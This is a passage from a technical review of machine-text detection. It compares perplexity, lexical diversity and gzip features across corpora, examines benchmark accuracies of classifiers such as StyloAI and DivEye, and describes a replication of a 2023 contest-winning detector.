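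In a more practical test, a real detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind cases such as a social media account with hundreds of posts. A teacher usually has a single essay, and a second one helps only if the student wrote both in the same way.

Their best possible detector also compares a text's exact probabilities under the human and machine distributions. Nobody knows the human distribution, so the theorem proves that the evidence exists but doesn't provide a way to extract it.

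Gallé and colleagues found that phrases repeated across a large collection of documents can help identify machine text. They had GPT-2 continue passages from 100 popular books on Project Gutenberg, then searched all the human and machine continuations together for strings of at least 20 characters that occurred three or more times. Strings such as "for long periods of time" look ordinary in any one document, and no document contained more than one of them, but they were more common in machine text. Gallé and colleagues used the strings as rough labels to train a set of small neural classifiers, with a few known human texts for contrast, and ranked the documents by the classifiers' combined scores. With the largest GPT-2 model they used, more than 90 percent of the 5,000 most suspicious documents were machine text under top-k sampling, and more than 80 percent under top-p.

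## Corpus comparisons: how far the features differ, and in which direction

Machine text should be more predictable than human text when its generator ran at a low temperature or with truncation. The size of that gap, and whether vocabulary also differs, must be measured. Researchers do this by computing the features for texts of known origin and comparing the averages for human and machine text, without training a classifier.

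### Predictability

In an early comparison from 2023, Mindner and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on school subjects such as biology and music and asked ChatGPT to write about the same topics. The most common GPT-2 perplexities were around 25 for the ChatGPT texts and closer to 50 for the human texts, though that version of ChatGPT is now outdated. The gap didn't appear when ChatGPT rephrased the Wikipedia excerpts instead of writing from a topic. A rephrased text probably still has a high perplexity because it keeps the original's names, dates and technical terms.

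*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026) used 200 texts from M4, a public collection of human and machine writing from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. Mean GPT-2 perplexity was 30.2 for the machine texts and 40.0 for the human ones. This is the expected direction, but the standard deviations were 12.2 and 19.3, so the two groups overlap heavily. If perplexities followed a bell curve, about 30 percent of the human texts would be more predictable than the average machine text, and a random machine text would have a lower perplexity than a random human text about two times in three, which is an AUROC of 0.67. These are rough estimates because real perplexities have a long upper tail. Most of the machine texts also came from Bloomz, an open model from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

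*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a current generator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, by asking it to rewrite 500 news articles by 50 authors in its own words while covering the same facts. The model refused four, which left 496 pairs. Mean surprisal, scored with Meta's small open model OPT-125M, was 2.95 for the human articles and 2.76 for the rewrites. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 19 and 16. Relative to the human figure, the gap is smaller than in the other two comparisons, possibly because the rewrites had to keep the facts and attributed statements of the originals. The three studies used different scoring models, so any comparison between them is loose.

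### Vocabulary and text length

The direction of the difference is less consistent for lexical diversity. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports the averages of about thirty features in three public collections. Machine text had a higher type-token ratio than human text in PAN, a collection of essays, news and fiction from a 2025 contest. It had a lower ratio in COLING, which comes from another 2025 contest and covers Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and similar sources. The ratios were equal in Ghostbuster, a research benchmark of student essays, creative writing and news.

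| Collection | Mean words, human | Mean words, machine | TTR, human | TTR, machine | Human TTR at machine length (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 695 | 575 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.643 |
| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.525 |

Human texts are longer in all three collections, and TTR falls as texts get longer, so the last column gives an estimate of how much of the TTR gap comes from length. The estimate assumes that TTR falls at the rate in the earlier example, from 0.60 at 100 words to 0.40 at 400. At that rate, cutting PAN's human texts to the length of its machine texts would raise their TTR from 0.555 to 0.587, closing nearly the whole gap. At the steeper rate implied by the 2024 debate figures, the human TTR would reach 0.599, above the machine TTR. The PAN figures are therefore not evidence that machine text has a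 richer vocabulary.

In Ghostbuster, the same adjustment turns a tie into a small lead for human text, and in COLING it widens human text's existing lead. These two estimates are less reliable. Dividing the mean number of distinct words by the mean number of words gives 0.55 for PAN's human texts, close to the reported average ratio, but 0.42 for COLING's and 0.37 for Ghostbuster's, far below their reported averages. This is probably because COLING and Ghostbuster mix very short documents with long ones, and the short ones raise the average ratio. If so, average lengths are a poor guide to the typical document in either collection.

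Human sentences varied more in length than machine sentences in every collection, with standard deviations of 14.7 words against 8.6 in PAN, 8.9 against 7.9 in COLING and 7.6 against 6.1 in Ghostbuster. The gap in PAN is about six times the gap in COLING. PAN's human text draws heavily on published fiction and on authors told to disguise their style, so ordinary writers probably differ less from a language model.

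### Predictable but hard to compress

Some detectors use the gzip ratio as an easily computed proxy for predictability. The ratio is a text's size after compression with gzip, a common file-compression program, divided by its original size, so repetitive text gets a low value. In the M4 sample, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports a ratio of 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. The machine text was therefore harder to compress, even though it was more predictable to GPT-2.

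A text made of many different but conventional phrases has low perplexity and a high gzip ratio. Gzip uses only the file it is compressing. It replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence and gives frequent characters shorter codes. The sentence "The committee will publish its final report later this year" repeats no phrase, so gzip has to store nearly all of it. GPT-2 was trained on a large amount of English, so it would give most of those words a fairly high probability.

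*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* gives roughly this explanation, suggesting that generators choose safe continuations while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do. The verbs in the study's M4 texts fit this explanation, with the ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs averaging 0.76 in machine text and 0.57 in human text. The machine texts had fewer verbs, about 50 against 62, but adjusting for this with the steeper of the two length corrections above would raise the human ratio only to about 0.62.

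Length may still explain the compression result. Short files compress less well because gzip has less earlier text to refer back to, and the lower verb count suggests that the machine texts were shorter. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length by keeping only documents of 466 to 489 words from a corpus in which people and six models, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, had continued the same passages. The machine text was more compressible, even though the GPT models had comparatively high lexical diversity. The gap also grew along the text, as the compression ratio levelled off for human text after about 20 sentences but kept falling for machine text. On short posts, however, text from Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, was slightly harder to compress than text from Reddit.

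Machine text was also more compressible in all three collections that Pudasaini and colleagues measured, though by only 0.007 in PAN. The machine text in PAN was also shorter, which should have made it harder to compress, so the true difference is probably somewhat larger. The M4 sample looks like the exception. A detector that treated the gzip ratio and a language model's perplexity as interchangeable would have got the direction of one of them wrong there, so the gzip ratio can't replace perplexity.

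### ChatGPT against 240 writers

The most careful study of diversity alone is *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025). The participants were 240 people recruited online, half of them native speakers of English and half not. Each half included 30 people at each of four education levels (high school, bachelor's, master's and doctorate). Everyone wrote at least 250 words on whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specialising in one, a question from an old English-proficiency exam. Four ChatGPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini) then each answered the same question 30 times at default settings.

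Kendro and colleagues reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "write" and "wrote" counted as one, and took six measurements:

- Volume is the number of words.
- Abundance is the number of distinct words.
- Variety is MATTR with a 50-word window, which they report as the average number of distinct words per window.
- Evenness is how equally the text spreads its words over its vocabulary.
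- Disparity is how many of the words share a meaning, so it picks up synonyms.
- Dispersion is how often a word recurs within 20 words of its last use, so a lower value means more variety.

The ChatGPT essays scored as much more diverse on five of these measures and modestly more diverse on disparity. The table gives the means for three of the measures.

| Writer | Words | Distinct words per 50 | Repetition within 20 words |
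|---|---|---|---|
| Eight human groups (range of means) | 266–287 | 38.3–38.7 | 16.1–16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

Length cannot explain this, at least for the last two columns, because both are measured over fixed stretches of text. GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest machine essays, yet they had more variety than those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The human groups hardly differed from one another, and neither education nor native language made a significant difference on the six measures taken together.

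The newer models were further from the human writers than the older ones. On the variety measure, the average GPT-3.5 essay was about 1.5 human standard deviations above the human mean. If human scores are normally distributed, roughly one person in fourteen would write something more varied. The average o4-mini essay was about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which almost nobody would match. The machine essays' scores were also much closer together, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with about 1.9 for human essays. Disparity was the only measure on which some models resembled the human writers, since neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4.5 differed significantly from any of the eight groups.

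Kendro and colleagues then trained linear support vector machines on the four measures that don't depend on length. The first, which separated human from machine essays, classified 70 of 72 test essays correctly (97.2 percent), with one error in each direction. Dispersion contributed most. A second classifier identified which ChatGPT model wrote an essay 62.5 percent of the time, where guessing gives 25 percent. The same measures sorted the human writers no better than about chance. A classifier for native against non-native speakers was right 44.4 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent, and one for education level was right 25.9 percent of the time, where guessing gives 25 percent. A final classifier, which assigned each essay to one of all twelve groups, got 23 of 27 machine essays right and one of 45 human essays.

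The 97.2 percent is impressive for four numbers, but the result is narrow because all the essays answer one question and all the machine text comes from one company's models at default settings. The test included only 46 human essays, and one false alarm among them is compatible with a true false positive rate from near zero to about one in nine. Kendro and colleagues also acknowledge that the human writers, who were paid a flat fee, may have hurried.

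### More diverse or less?

Many studies reach the opposite conclusion, that machine text is less diverse than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, calls this finding almost universal and lists only two exceptions. Most of the studies behind that judgment date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested early generators. This probably explains part of the disagreement, since Kendro and colleagues also note in their own review that older models were often less diverse than people and newer models more diverse.

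Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, give the strongest evidence for the newer pattern. They had 18 recent models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, and computed MTLD on 120 outputs per model in each domain. Every model scored above the human average in all four domains, so they dropped their plan to treat low diversity as a sign of bad machine prose. Some of the gap is probably an artefact of length, because many of the human tweets and chat messages are too short for MTLD to work properly. Emails give the fairest comparison. The human emails, from the Enron archive, have a median length of 90 words, and the tasks asked the models for emails of similar length. The human emails had a mean MTLD of 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

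*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, that newer models have become less diverse. It compares opening paragraphs from the New York Times with versions that models wrote from the same headlines. Some of these were base models from 2023, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and others were newer instruction-trained models such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The newer models' text was less diverse than both the older models' text and the newspaper's. The study measured the diversity of grammatical word types, such as a verb that requires a particular kind of complement, rather than of vocabulary. A text can use many different nouns that all behave alike grammatically, so this result is compatible with the high MTLD of recent models. The newer models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, which have their own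 grammar. All the machine text was generated at a temperature of 0.7 with truncation.

The choice of human writing for comparison matters at least as much. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were less diverse than people when writing stories but more lexically diverse when writing the next line of a conversation. The human dialogue had the lowest lexical diversity of any human text in the study, which made it easier for models to exceed. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Mini is only 6 percent above the Enron emails, so a slightly more varied set of human emails would reverse the order. Models also don't all fall on the same side of the human average. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which measured MATTR in English and Czech, found that several models, notably some of Anthropic's, came close to human texts at both temperatures tested.

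Roongta and colleagues conclude that calling machine writing lexically poor means little without naming the human corpus and controlling for length. The same is true of calling it lexically rich. On the evidence so far, recent chatbots at default settings seem to use a more varied vocabulary than most everyday human writing. The older finding of lower diversity was probably right for many older models, though it probably also resulted partly from measuring long machine answers with raw TTR. It is therefore unsafe to build either direction into a detector as a fixed rule. Diversity can still help a classifier that learns the direction from its training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) found diversity measures to be the most consistent features across 30 models and ten kinds of text.

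### From averages to single texts

A reliable difference in averages can fail to identify individual texts, as with the rewritten news articles in Cekini and colleagues. The rewrites were more predictable than the originals and had a higher mean MTLD (134.7 against 103.0) at nearly the same length (496 words against 511). They used longer and rarer words, but where the context made those words easy to guess. In "the two countries restored diplomatic relations", for example, "diplomatic" is uncommon but not surprising.

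Both differences are consistent from pair to pair. Surprisal fell by 6.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and MTLD rose by 31.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 20.4 points. If the differences are normally distributed, more than nine in ten rewrites were more predictable than their originals, and more than nine in ten were more diverse. Paired statistical tests give extremely small p-values for both differences.

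A detector has to classify a single article without its paired version, by comparing it with human articles in general, which vary by subject and author. The standard deviation of MTLD was 21.1 for human articles and 29.9 for machine rewrites. If the values are normally distributed, a random rewrite is more diverse than a random human article about 81 percent of the time, and more predictable about 75 percent of the time. Both rates are well above chance but too low to support an accusation. To limit false positives to 1 percent of human articles, an MTLD cut-off would have to be about 152, and it would catch only about 28 percent of the rewrites. A surprisal cut-off with the same false positive rate would catch about 4 percent.

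## Benchmark tests: accuracy when training and test texts match

Classifiers that combine several features do far better in published tests than a single cut-off did on the rewritten news articles, and accuracies above 95 percent are common. Most of these are matched tests, in which researchers gather texts from a set of sources and generators, train the classifier on a random part of them and test it on the rest. The test texts are new to the classifier, but it was trained on others on the same subjects, from the same websites and by the same generators. A matched test is therefore close to the best case for a detector.

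### Two early detectors

In *StyloAI*, Opara (2024) computed 31 features for each text. Most are simple counts and ratios, such as distinct words, TTR, contractions and question marks. The rest include readability formulas, sentiment scores and counts of named people and dates. None measures predictability. Opara trained six standard classifiers with default settings on these features, and a random forest did best.

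The generators in these tests are obsolete, but Opara ran the same detector on two collections and got very different results. On AuTexTification, a collection from a 2023 contest, the forest was right 81 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.88. On a set of 200 texts about school subjects, it was right 98 percent of the time. (Opara calls the smaller set an education dataset, but no student wrote any of it. It is Mindner and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia excerpts and ChatGPT texts.)

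The features and the type of classifier stayed the same, so the 17-point gap comes from the texts. AuTexTification has 55,677 tweets, reviews, how-to articles, news items and legal documents. Humans wrote about half of them, and several models wrote the rest. In the small set, the detector only has to tell ChatGPT's writing from Wikipedia's, which is heavily edited. Tweets probably lower the AuTexTification score too, because a ratio like TTR is not very informative for a text of only 20 words.

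The 98 percent figure is also imprecise. Opara describes five rounds that each tested a tenth of the data, or 100 texts across all five, so 98 percent means about two errors. The true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93 percent, which is still far above 81 percent.

Opara also compares StyloAI with entries in the AuTexTification contest, where its F1 of 0.81 is just above the 0.80 of the team TALN-UPF. This comparison is unfair to the team. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) explain in *StylOch at PAN* that the contest trained detectors on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tested them on reviews and news. Opara pooled all five kinds of text and drew the test texts from the pool. Under the contest's rules, an earlier boosted-tree detector by Ochab and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.54.

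*Detecting AI Authorship*, a 2023 workshop paper by André, Eriksen and colleagues, describes a detector that measures predictability. They took 2,100 research abstracts from before 2021 and gave the titles to GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.7, which produced 1,953 usable machine abstracts. Their seven features were GPT-2 perplexity, grammar errors per token, average token length, the frequency of function words, and type-token ratios for single words, pairs and triples. A random forest of only 20 trees reached a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.979 on the 15 percent of abstracts held back for testing. It wrongly flagged 4 of 318 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 1.3 percent, and missed 6 of 290 machine abstracts.

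The result is less impressive because their other detector, a logistic regression on weighted counts of word sequences, had a precision of 0.988 without using any of the seven features. André and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 kept reusing the same long phrases, including some five-word sequences that appeared more than 100 times, so almost any method that looks at the words would probably do well on this collection. They prefer the forest because its scores were close to 0 or 1, while the word-sequence detector's scores clustered around 0.3 and 0.7. But confident scores on matched texts are weak evidence that a detector would be right about other texts.

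### Thirty features on PAN and COLING

Pudasaini and colleagues ran much larger matched tests. For each collection, they started with 38 features and removed the least useful one at a time until 30 remained. They then trained a support vector machine, XGBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on those 30.

One of the 38 features, the "predictability score", is misleadingly named because it involves no language model. It is the negative logarithm of each word's relative frequency in the document, averaged over every word in the text. "I saw a man with a saw" scores 2.24 bits. "The committee will publish its final report later this year" scores 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten words, because no word repeats. The second sentence would be fairly easy to predict with GPT-2, so the score measures repetition, not predictability in the usual sense. Pudasaini and colleagues' list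 of the 30 selected features omits the score but includes word entropy, which is nearly the same quantity. Their results are evidence about vocabulary, grammar and layout, and have almost no bearing on perplexity.

The PAN 2025 collection has 23,707 training texts. About twenty generators wrote the machine texts, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini and several Gemini and Llama models, none of them current. The table gives F1 for the machine class on a scale of 0 to 100.

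| Classifier | F1 | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 6.03% | 2.03% |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 6.50% | 2.55% |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 11.04% | 2.42% |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 10.81% | 3.20% |

(The published false positive rate for logistic regression is 10.08 percent, but its published precision and recall imply 10.81, so two digits have probably changed places.)

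The random forest has an F1 near 96 but still flags one human text in nine as machine-generated. Its F1 is high partly because the measure ignores correctly classified human texts, and partly because 64 percent of the test texts are machine-generated. With the same error rates on a balanced test, its F1 would be about 93.6. In a separate tenfold cross-validation, the support vector machine and XGBoost were statistically indistinguishable, and both scored reliably higher than the random forest and logistic regression.

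Pudasaini and colleagues compare these scores with the contest's leaderboard, where the best fine-tuned network has an F1 of 98.90, a word-count baseline 90.40 and Binoculars 86.60. Their support vector machine's score would place it second, but the two sets of scores probably come from different tests. The error rates in the table exactly fit the 1,277 human and 2,312 machine texts of the contest's public validation set, whereas the leaderboard scores come from a hidden final test that included unfamiliar generators and texts altered to evade detection.

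The hidden test was much harder for simple classifiers. The word-count baseline is a support vector machine that uses TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words found in few documents. Ochab and colleagues report that its average over the contest's five measures fell from 0.978 on the validation set to 0.922 in the final test. Their boosted trees, which used about 4,600 frequencies of words and grammatical patterns and trained on more than 500,000 texts, fell from 0.976 to 0.897. The 30-feature support vector machine did about as well as the word-count baseline on the public texts, but in the final test the baseline finished well behind the best fine-tuned network. That network wrongly flagged only 0.6 percent of human texts and missed 1.8 percent of machine texts. The true gap between the 30-feature detector and the network is therefore probably much larger than the 1.6 points in the leaderboard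 comparison.

Most of that gap seems to come from the inputs, not the type of classifier. In *Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave four standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, PAN texts in the form of embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. A majority vote of the four reached an F1 of about 99.4, on a par with their fine-tuned networks. However, embeddings are much harder to interpret than features such as sentence length.

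COLING 2025 is a far larger collection, with 610,767 English training texts. The random forest had the best F1, at 80.25. XGBoost reached 78.53, the support vector machine 76.79 and logistic regression 75.50.

The random forest had an F1 of 80 but misclassified most human texts. On 10,000 test texts, it caught 6,141 of 6,280 machine texts and wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74 percent. A program that answered "machine" every time would get an F1 of about 77 on this mix, and the support vector machine and logistic regression did no better than that. Macro F1 is a fairer measure here. The forest's counts give a macro F1 of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Pudasaini and colleagues place their detector seventh in the contest, but that ranking doesn't hold because the contest ranked entries by macro F1.

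The forest may have favoured the "machine" label because its training data had about five machine texts for every three human ones. Layout also played a part. The human texts it recognised had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it correctly flagged.

### Five features and a random forest

*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (November 2025) describes the five-feature random forest used earlier as the first example of a simple classifier. The forest's perplexity feature comes from an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences in human text and is much cruder than GPT-2.

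On its own, the forest classified 78.5 percent of the texts correctly, with an AUROC of 0.850. The machine texts in training came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, while those in the test came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a paraphrasing program, so its score would probably be higher on a matched test. On this unmatched test, a word-count support vector machine scored 75.4 percent and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned network, scored 89.2 percent.

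The forest's published figures are also inconsistent. A precision of 81.2 percent and a recall of 65.4 percent on a balanced test imply an accuracy of about 75 percent and an F1 of about 0.72, but the published F1 is 0.780. If the recall figure is right, the forest missed about a third of the machine texts. The full system combines the forest with RoBERTa and a score based on small changes to the text, and gives the forest only about 15 percent of the weight.

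### DivEye: how surprisal changes along a text

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, use nothing but surprisal in a detector they call DivEye. They argue that people mix routine phrases with bursts of unexpected wording, while generators keep a steadier level, and that a text's average surprisal hides this difference. DivEye works as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads the text, up to 1,024 tokens, and gives each token a surprisal.
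2. The program computes the mean and variance of these values, and also their skewness and kurtosis. Skewness is high when a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest, and kurtosis is high when extreme values account for much of the variation.
3. It subtracts each surprisal from the next one. The results, called first differences, measure how sharply surprisal jumps from token to token, and the program keeps their mean and variance.
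4. It repeats the subtraction on the first differences to get second differences. From these it keeps the variance, the entropy after sorting the values into 20 bins, and the autocorrelation, which measures whether each value helps to predict the next.
5. XGBoost trains on these nine numbers for texts of known origin.

The differences between consecutive surprisals matter because the statistics in step 2 ignore order. Suppose one six-token text has surprisals of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 bits, and another has 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5. Their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis are identical. The differences are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 for the first text and 4, −4, 4, −4, 4 for the second, with variances of 3.2 and 19.2, so a classifier can use them to tell the texts apart.

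The mean of the first differences is a strange choice. When the differences are added up, every surprisal except the first and last cancels out, so the mean is the last surprisal minus the first, divided by the number of steps. It is 0.8 for both of these texts and close to zero for any long one. It doesn't measure the typical size of the jumps, although Basani and Chen present it that way. If it helps the classifier at all, that may be because it partly reflects the text's length.

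Basani and Chen call the features zero-shot because computing them requires no labelled examples. The XGBoost step does need labelled examples, so DivEye is a simple classifier rather than a threshold score like Binoculars. The table gives AUROCs from the three matched tests on MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text and 27 generators. BiScope is also a classifier trained on language-model features, and Longformer is a neural network fine-tuned on MAGE.

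| Test texts | DivEye | BiScope | Binoculars | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of text, one generator (GPT-J) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Stories only, many generators | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Many kinds of text, many generators | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

DivEye beats Binoculars easily, but it was trained on thousands of MAGE texts and Binoculars on none. Its lead over BiScope is better evidence that the nine features are useful, though that lead is small on the mixed test. There DivEye correctly classified 82.6 percent of machine texts and 73.7 percent of human ones, so it wrongly flagged about one human text in four. When Basani and Chen cut the mixed texts short, DivEye's AUROC was 0.62 at 10 tokens and reached 0.88 only at 256.

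DivEye did much better on RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of text and twelve generators. Its AUROC was 0.984, and it caught 93.6 percent of machine texts at a 5 percent false positive rate. Binoculars caught 79.0 percent, and the two best fine-tuned networks caught 93.9 and 94.9 percent. DivEye came close to the fine-tuned networks using only nine numbers and one pass of GPT-2, which is a strong result even if most of RAID's generators are old.

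A combined detector can also use the nine features together with another detector's score. Adding BiScope raised the AUROC on the mixed MAGE test from 0.88 to 0.93. Adding Binoculars gave 0.87, slightly worse than DivEye alone. The 11 percent improvement that Basani and Chen report for that combination is relative to Binoculars.

### Differences due to the corpus and to the method

| Detector | Corpus | Features | Classifier | Score |
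|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opara | AuTexTification, five kinds of text | 31 style features | Random forest | 81% accuracy |
| Opara | 200 Wikipedia and ChatGPT texts | The same 31 | Random forest | 98% accuracy |
| André and colleagues | 4,053 research abstracts | 7, with GPT-2 perplexity | Random forest | 98.4% accuracy, precision 0.986 |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | PAN 2025 | 30 style features | Support vector machine | F1 97.34 |
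| Pudasaini and colleagues | PAN 2025 | The same 30 | Random forest | F1 95.82 |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | COLING 2025 | 30, chosen again | Random forest | F1 80.25 |
| *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble* | 10,000 texts, generators new to the detector | 5, with n-gram perplexity | Random forest | 78.5% accuracy |
| Basani and Chen | MAGE, all texts and generators | 9 surprisal statistics | XGBoost | 78.2% accuracy, AUROC 0.88 |
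| Basani and Chen | RAID | The same 9 | XGBoost | AUROC 0.984 |

The last column mixes accuracy, F1 and AUROC, and every study chose its own texts, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. Comparisons are useful only between results that differ in one respect.

The same method can score very differently on different corpora. StyloAI's accuracy differs by 17 points between its two collections, and the F1 of Pudasaini and colleagues' random forest is more than 15 points lower on COLING than on PAN. Within a single benchmark, DivEye's AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.88 when the texts are no longer all stories. Scores for larger systems also vary. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) combined a fine-tuned network with boosted trees on 44 style features and a support vector machine on word and character sequences. The system scored 0.979 on the 2025 contest's test texts and 0.891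 on the 2026 ones.

The choice of simple classifier usually matters less. The four classifiers' F1 scores are within two points of each other on PAN and within five on COLING. The largest spread among these studies is Opara's on AuTexTification, from 71 percent for logistic regression to 81 percent for the random forest.

Changing the features can matter as much as changing the corpus. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) compared logistic regression on two kinds of features. The first was simple counts of surface patterns. The second was one number for each layer of a language model, measuring how far the model's internal representation of the text leaned towards the machine side. On DetectRL, a benchmark with four kinds of text and four older generators, the counts reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, and the internal representations reached at least 0.998. On MIRAGE, which includes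 human drafts that a model has polished or rewritten, the counts reached only 0.76 to 0.82.

Easy collections hide differences between detectors. On research abstracts, classifiers using plain word sequences did as well as those using seven carefully chosen features, and on MAGE's stories DivEye tied with a fine-tuned network. On mixed collections, DivEye reached 0.88 while the fine-tuned network stayed at 0.99. A detector with 98 percent accuracy on one generator and one kind of writing may therefore be no better, and could easily be worse, than one with 80 percent on a varied collection.

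## Ablation and replication: which features carry the accuracy

A benchmark score measures a detector as a whole and doesn't show which features its accuracy depends on. A feature may account for the accuracy on one corpus only because of how that corpus was collected, so anyone building a detector has reason to check. Researchers mostly use three methods to do so.

### Measuring what a feature contributes

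Ablation removes a group of features, trains the classifier again without it and compares the scores:

ablation drop = F1 with all features − F1 after removing the group and retraining

The drop is positive if the group helped and negative if the detector did better without it. Ablation understates the importance of features that have a substitute. Suppose a forest uses each text's perplexity under both GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. The two values are nearly the same, so removing either one barely changes accuracy, which might make perplexity look useless. Removing both could show that perplexity matters, which is a good reason to ablate whole groups.

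Permutation importance keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles one feature group's values among the test texts, so that each text might keep its own sentence lengths but get another text's perplexity. The drop in score shows how heavily this classifier depends on the group, even if a retrained one could do without it. Shuffling can also produce combinations of feature values that no real text would have, such as a perplexity of 10 under one scoring model and 90 under a nearly identical one, which are unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

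SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. For example, a forest might have an average machine score of 0.50 and score one text at 0.90. With only the text's perplexity filled in, the score would be 0.80, and with only its type-token ratio, it would be 0.70. Perplexity therefore adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The type-token ratio adds 0.20 or 0.10, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the 0.40 difference. With more features, the method averages over every possible order or estimates that average.

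The sign of a SHAP value also shows which way a feature moves the prediction. If high values of a feature tend to have positive SHAP values, the classifier treats a high value as evidence of machine text. But SHAP values only describe how the classifier uses its features, and they can be computed even for a classifier that is wrong about most texts.

### Rebuilding a contest winner

*I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe* (Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez, 2023) describes the detector that Skurla and colleagues later rebuilt. It won both the English and the Spanish human-or-machine tracks of the 2023 AuTexTification contest under the team name TALN-UPF. Its core is a small neural network whose input is how predictable each token is to four versions of GPT-2. The winning entry combined this network with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, each word's frequency in Google Books and the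 result of a grammar check. The team also entered a random forest that used the network's output and about 165 linguistic features, mostly shares of parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and rare words.

Sarvazyan, González and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023*, describe splitting each human text into an opening and a continuation, then giving the opening to models from the BLOOM and GPT-3 families. All the models ran at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, settings that should make text more predictable, so the corpus suits a test of predictability. The organisers then cut the human and machine continuations of the same opening to the length of the shorter one, which left texts of roughly 60 words and means a detector can gain very little from length.

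Skurla and colleagues could not reproduce the published numbers exactly, and they list the reasons:

- Przybyła and colleagues describe a random split of the data into training and development texts, but their public code uses a split by topic.
- They describe stopping the training at the first epoch (pass through the data) that scores within 0.01 of the best. The code instead runs for 20 epochs and saves the predictions from each, so nobody else can tell which epoch produced the contest entry.
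- The two Spanish GPT-2 models had gone offline by November 2025, and Skurla and colleagues had to use others.
- The team released neither the forest's code nor a full list of its linguistic features. Reconstructing them gave 163 features for English, against 165 in the original, and 311 for Spanish, against 299.

For the two neural combinations, the rebuilt scores differ from the published ones by 0.008 to 0.070, but the replication results varied more than this range suggests. When Skurla and colleagues ran the team's own public code, with small repairs, the combination of the predictability network and RoBERTa scored 0.603 on English human-or-machine detection. The published score was 0.740 and the rebuilt version reached 0.810, so the same design produced three scores spanning about 0.2. The macro F1 of the forest with the network's output changed almost as much, from 0.70 in the contest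 to 0.875 in the replication, and the cause is hard to trace because no code was released.

The predictability network alone was steadier, scoring 0.850 with the team's code and 0.887 in the rebuilt version. Either score would have beaten the winning 0.81 of Przybyła and colleagues, but they did not enter this network alone. Each team could submit only three entries per track.

They had a sensible reason to prefer the combination. Before the contest, they sorted the training texts into ten topics and tested each variant on topics it had not been trained on. The table compares those scores with the rebuilt system's scores on the contest's test texts, all given as macro F1 for English human-or-machine detection.

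| Detector | New topics, Przybyła and colleagues | Reviews and news, Skurla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability network alone | 0.85 | 0.887 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa alone | 0.84 | 0.564 |
| Both combined | 0.93 | 0.810 |
| Both, plus word frequency and grammar | 0.93 | 0.796 |
| Random forest on linguistic features | 0.74 | 0.409 |
| The same forest with the network's output | 0.89 | 0.875 |
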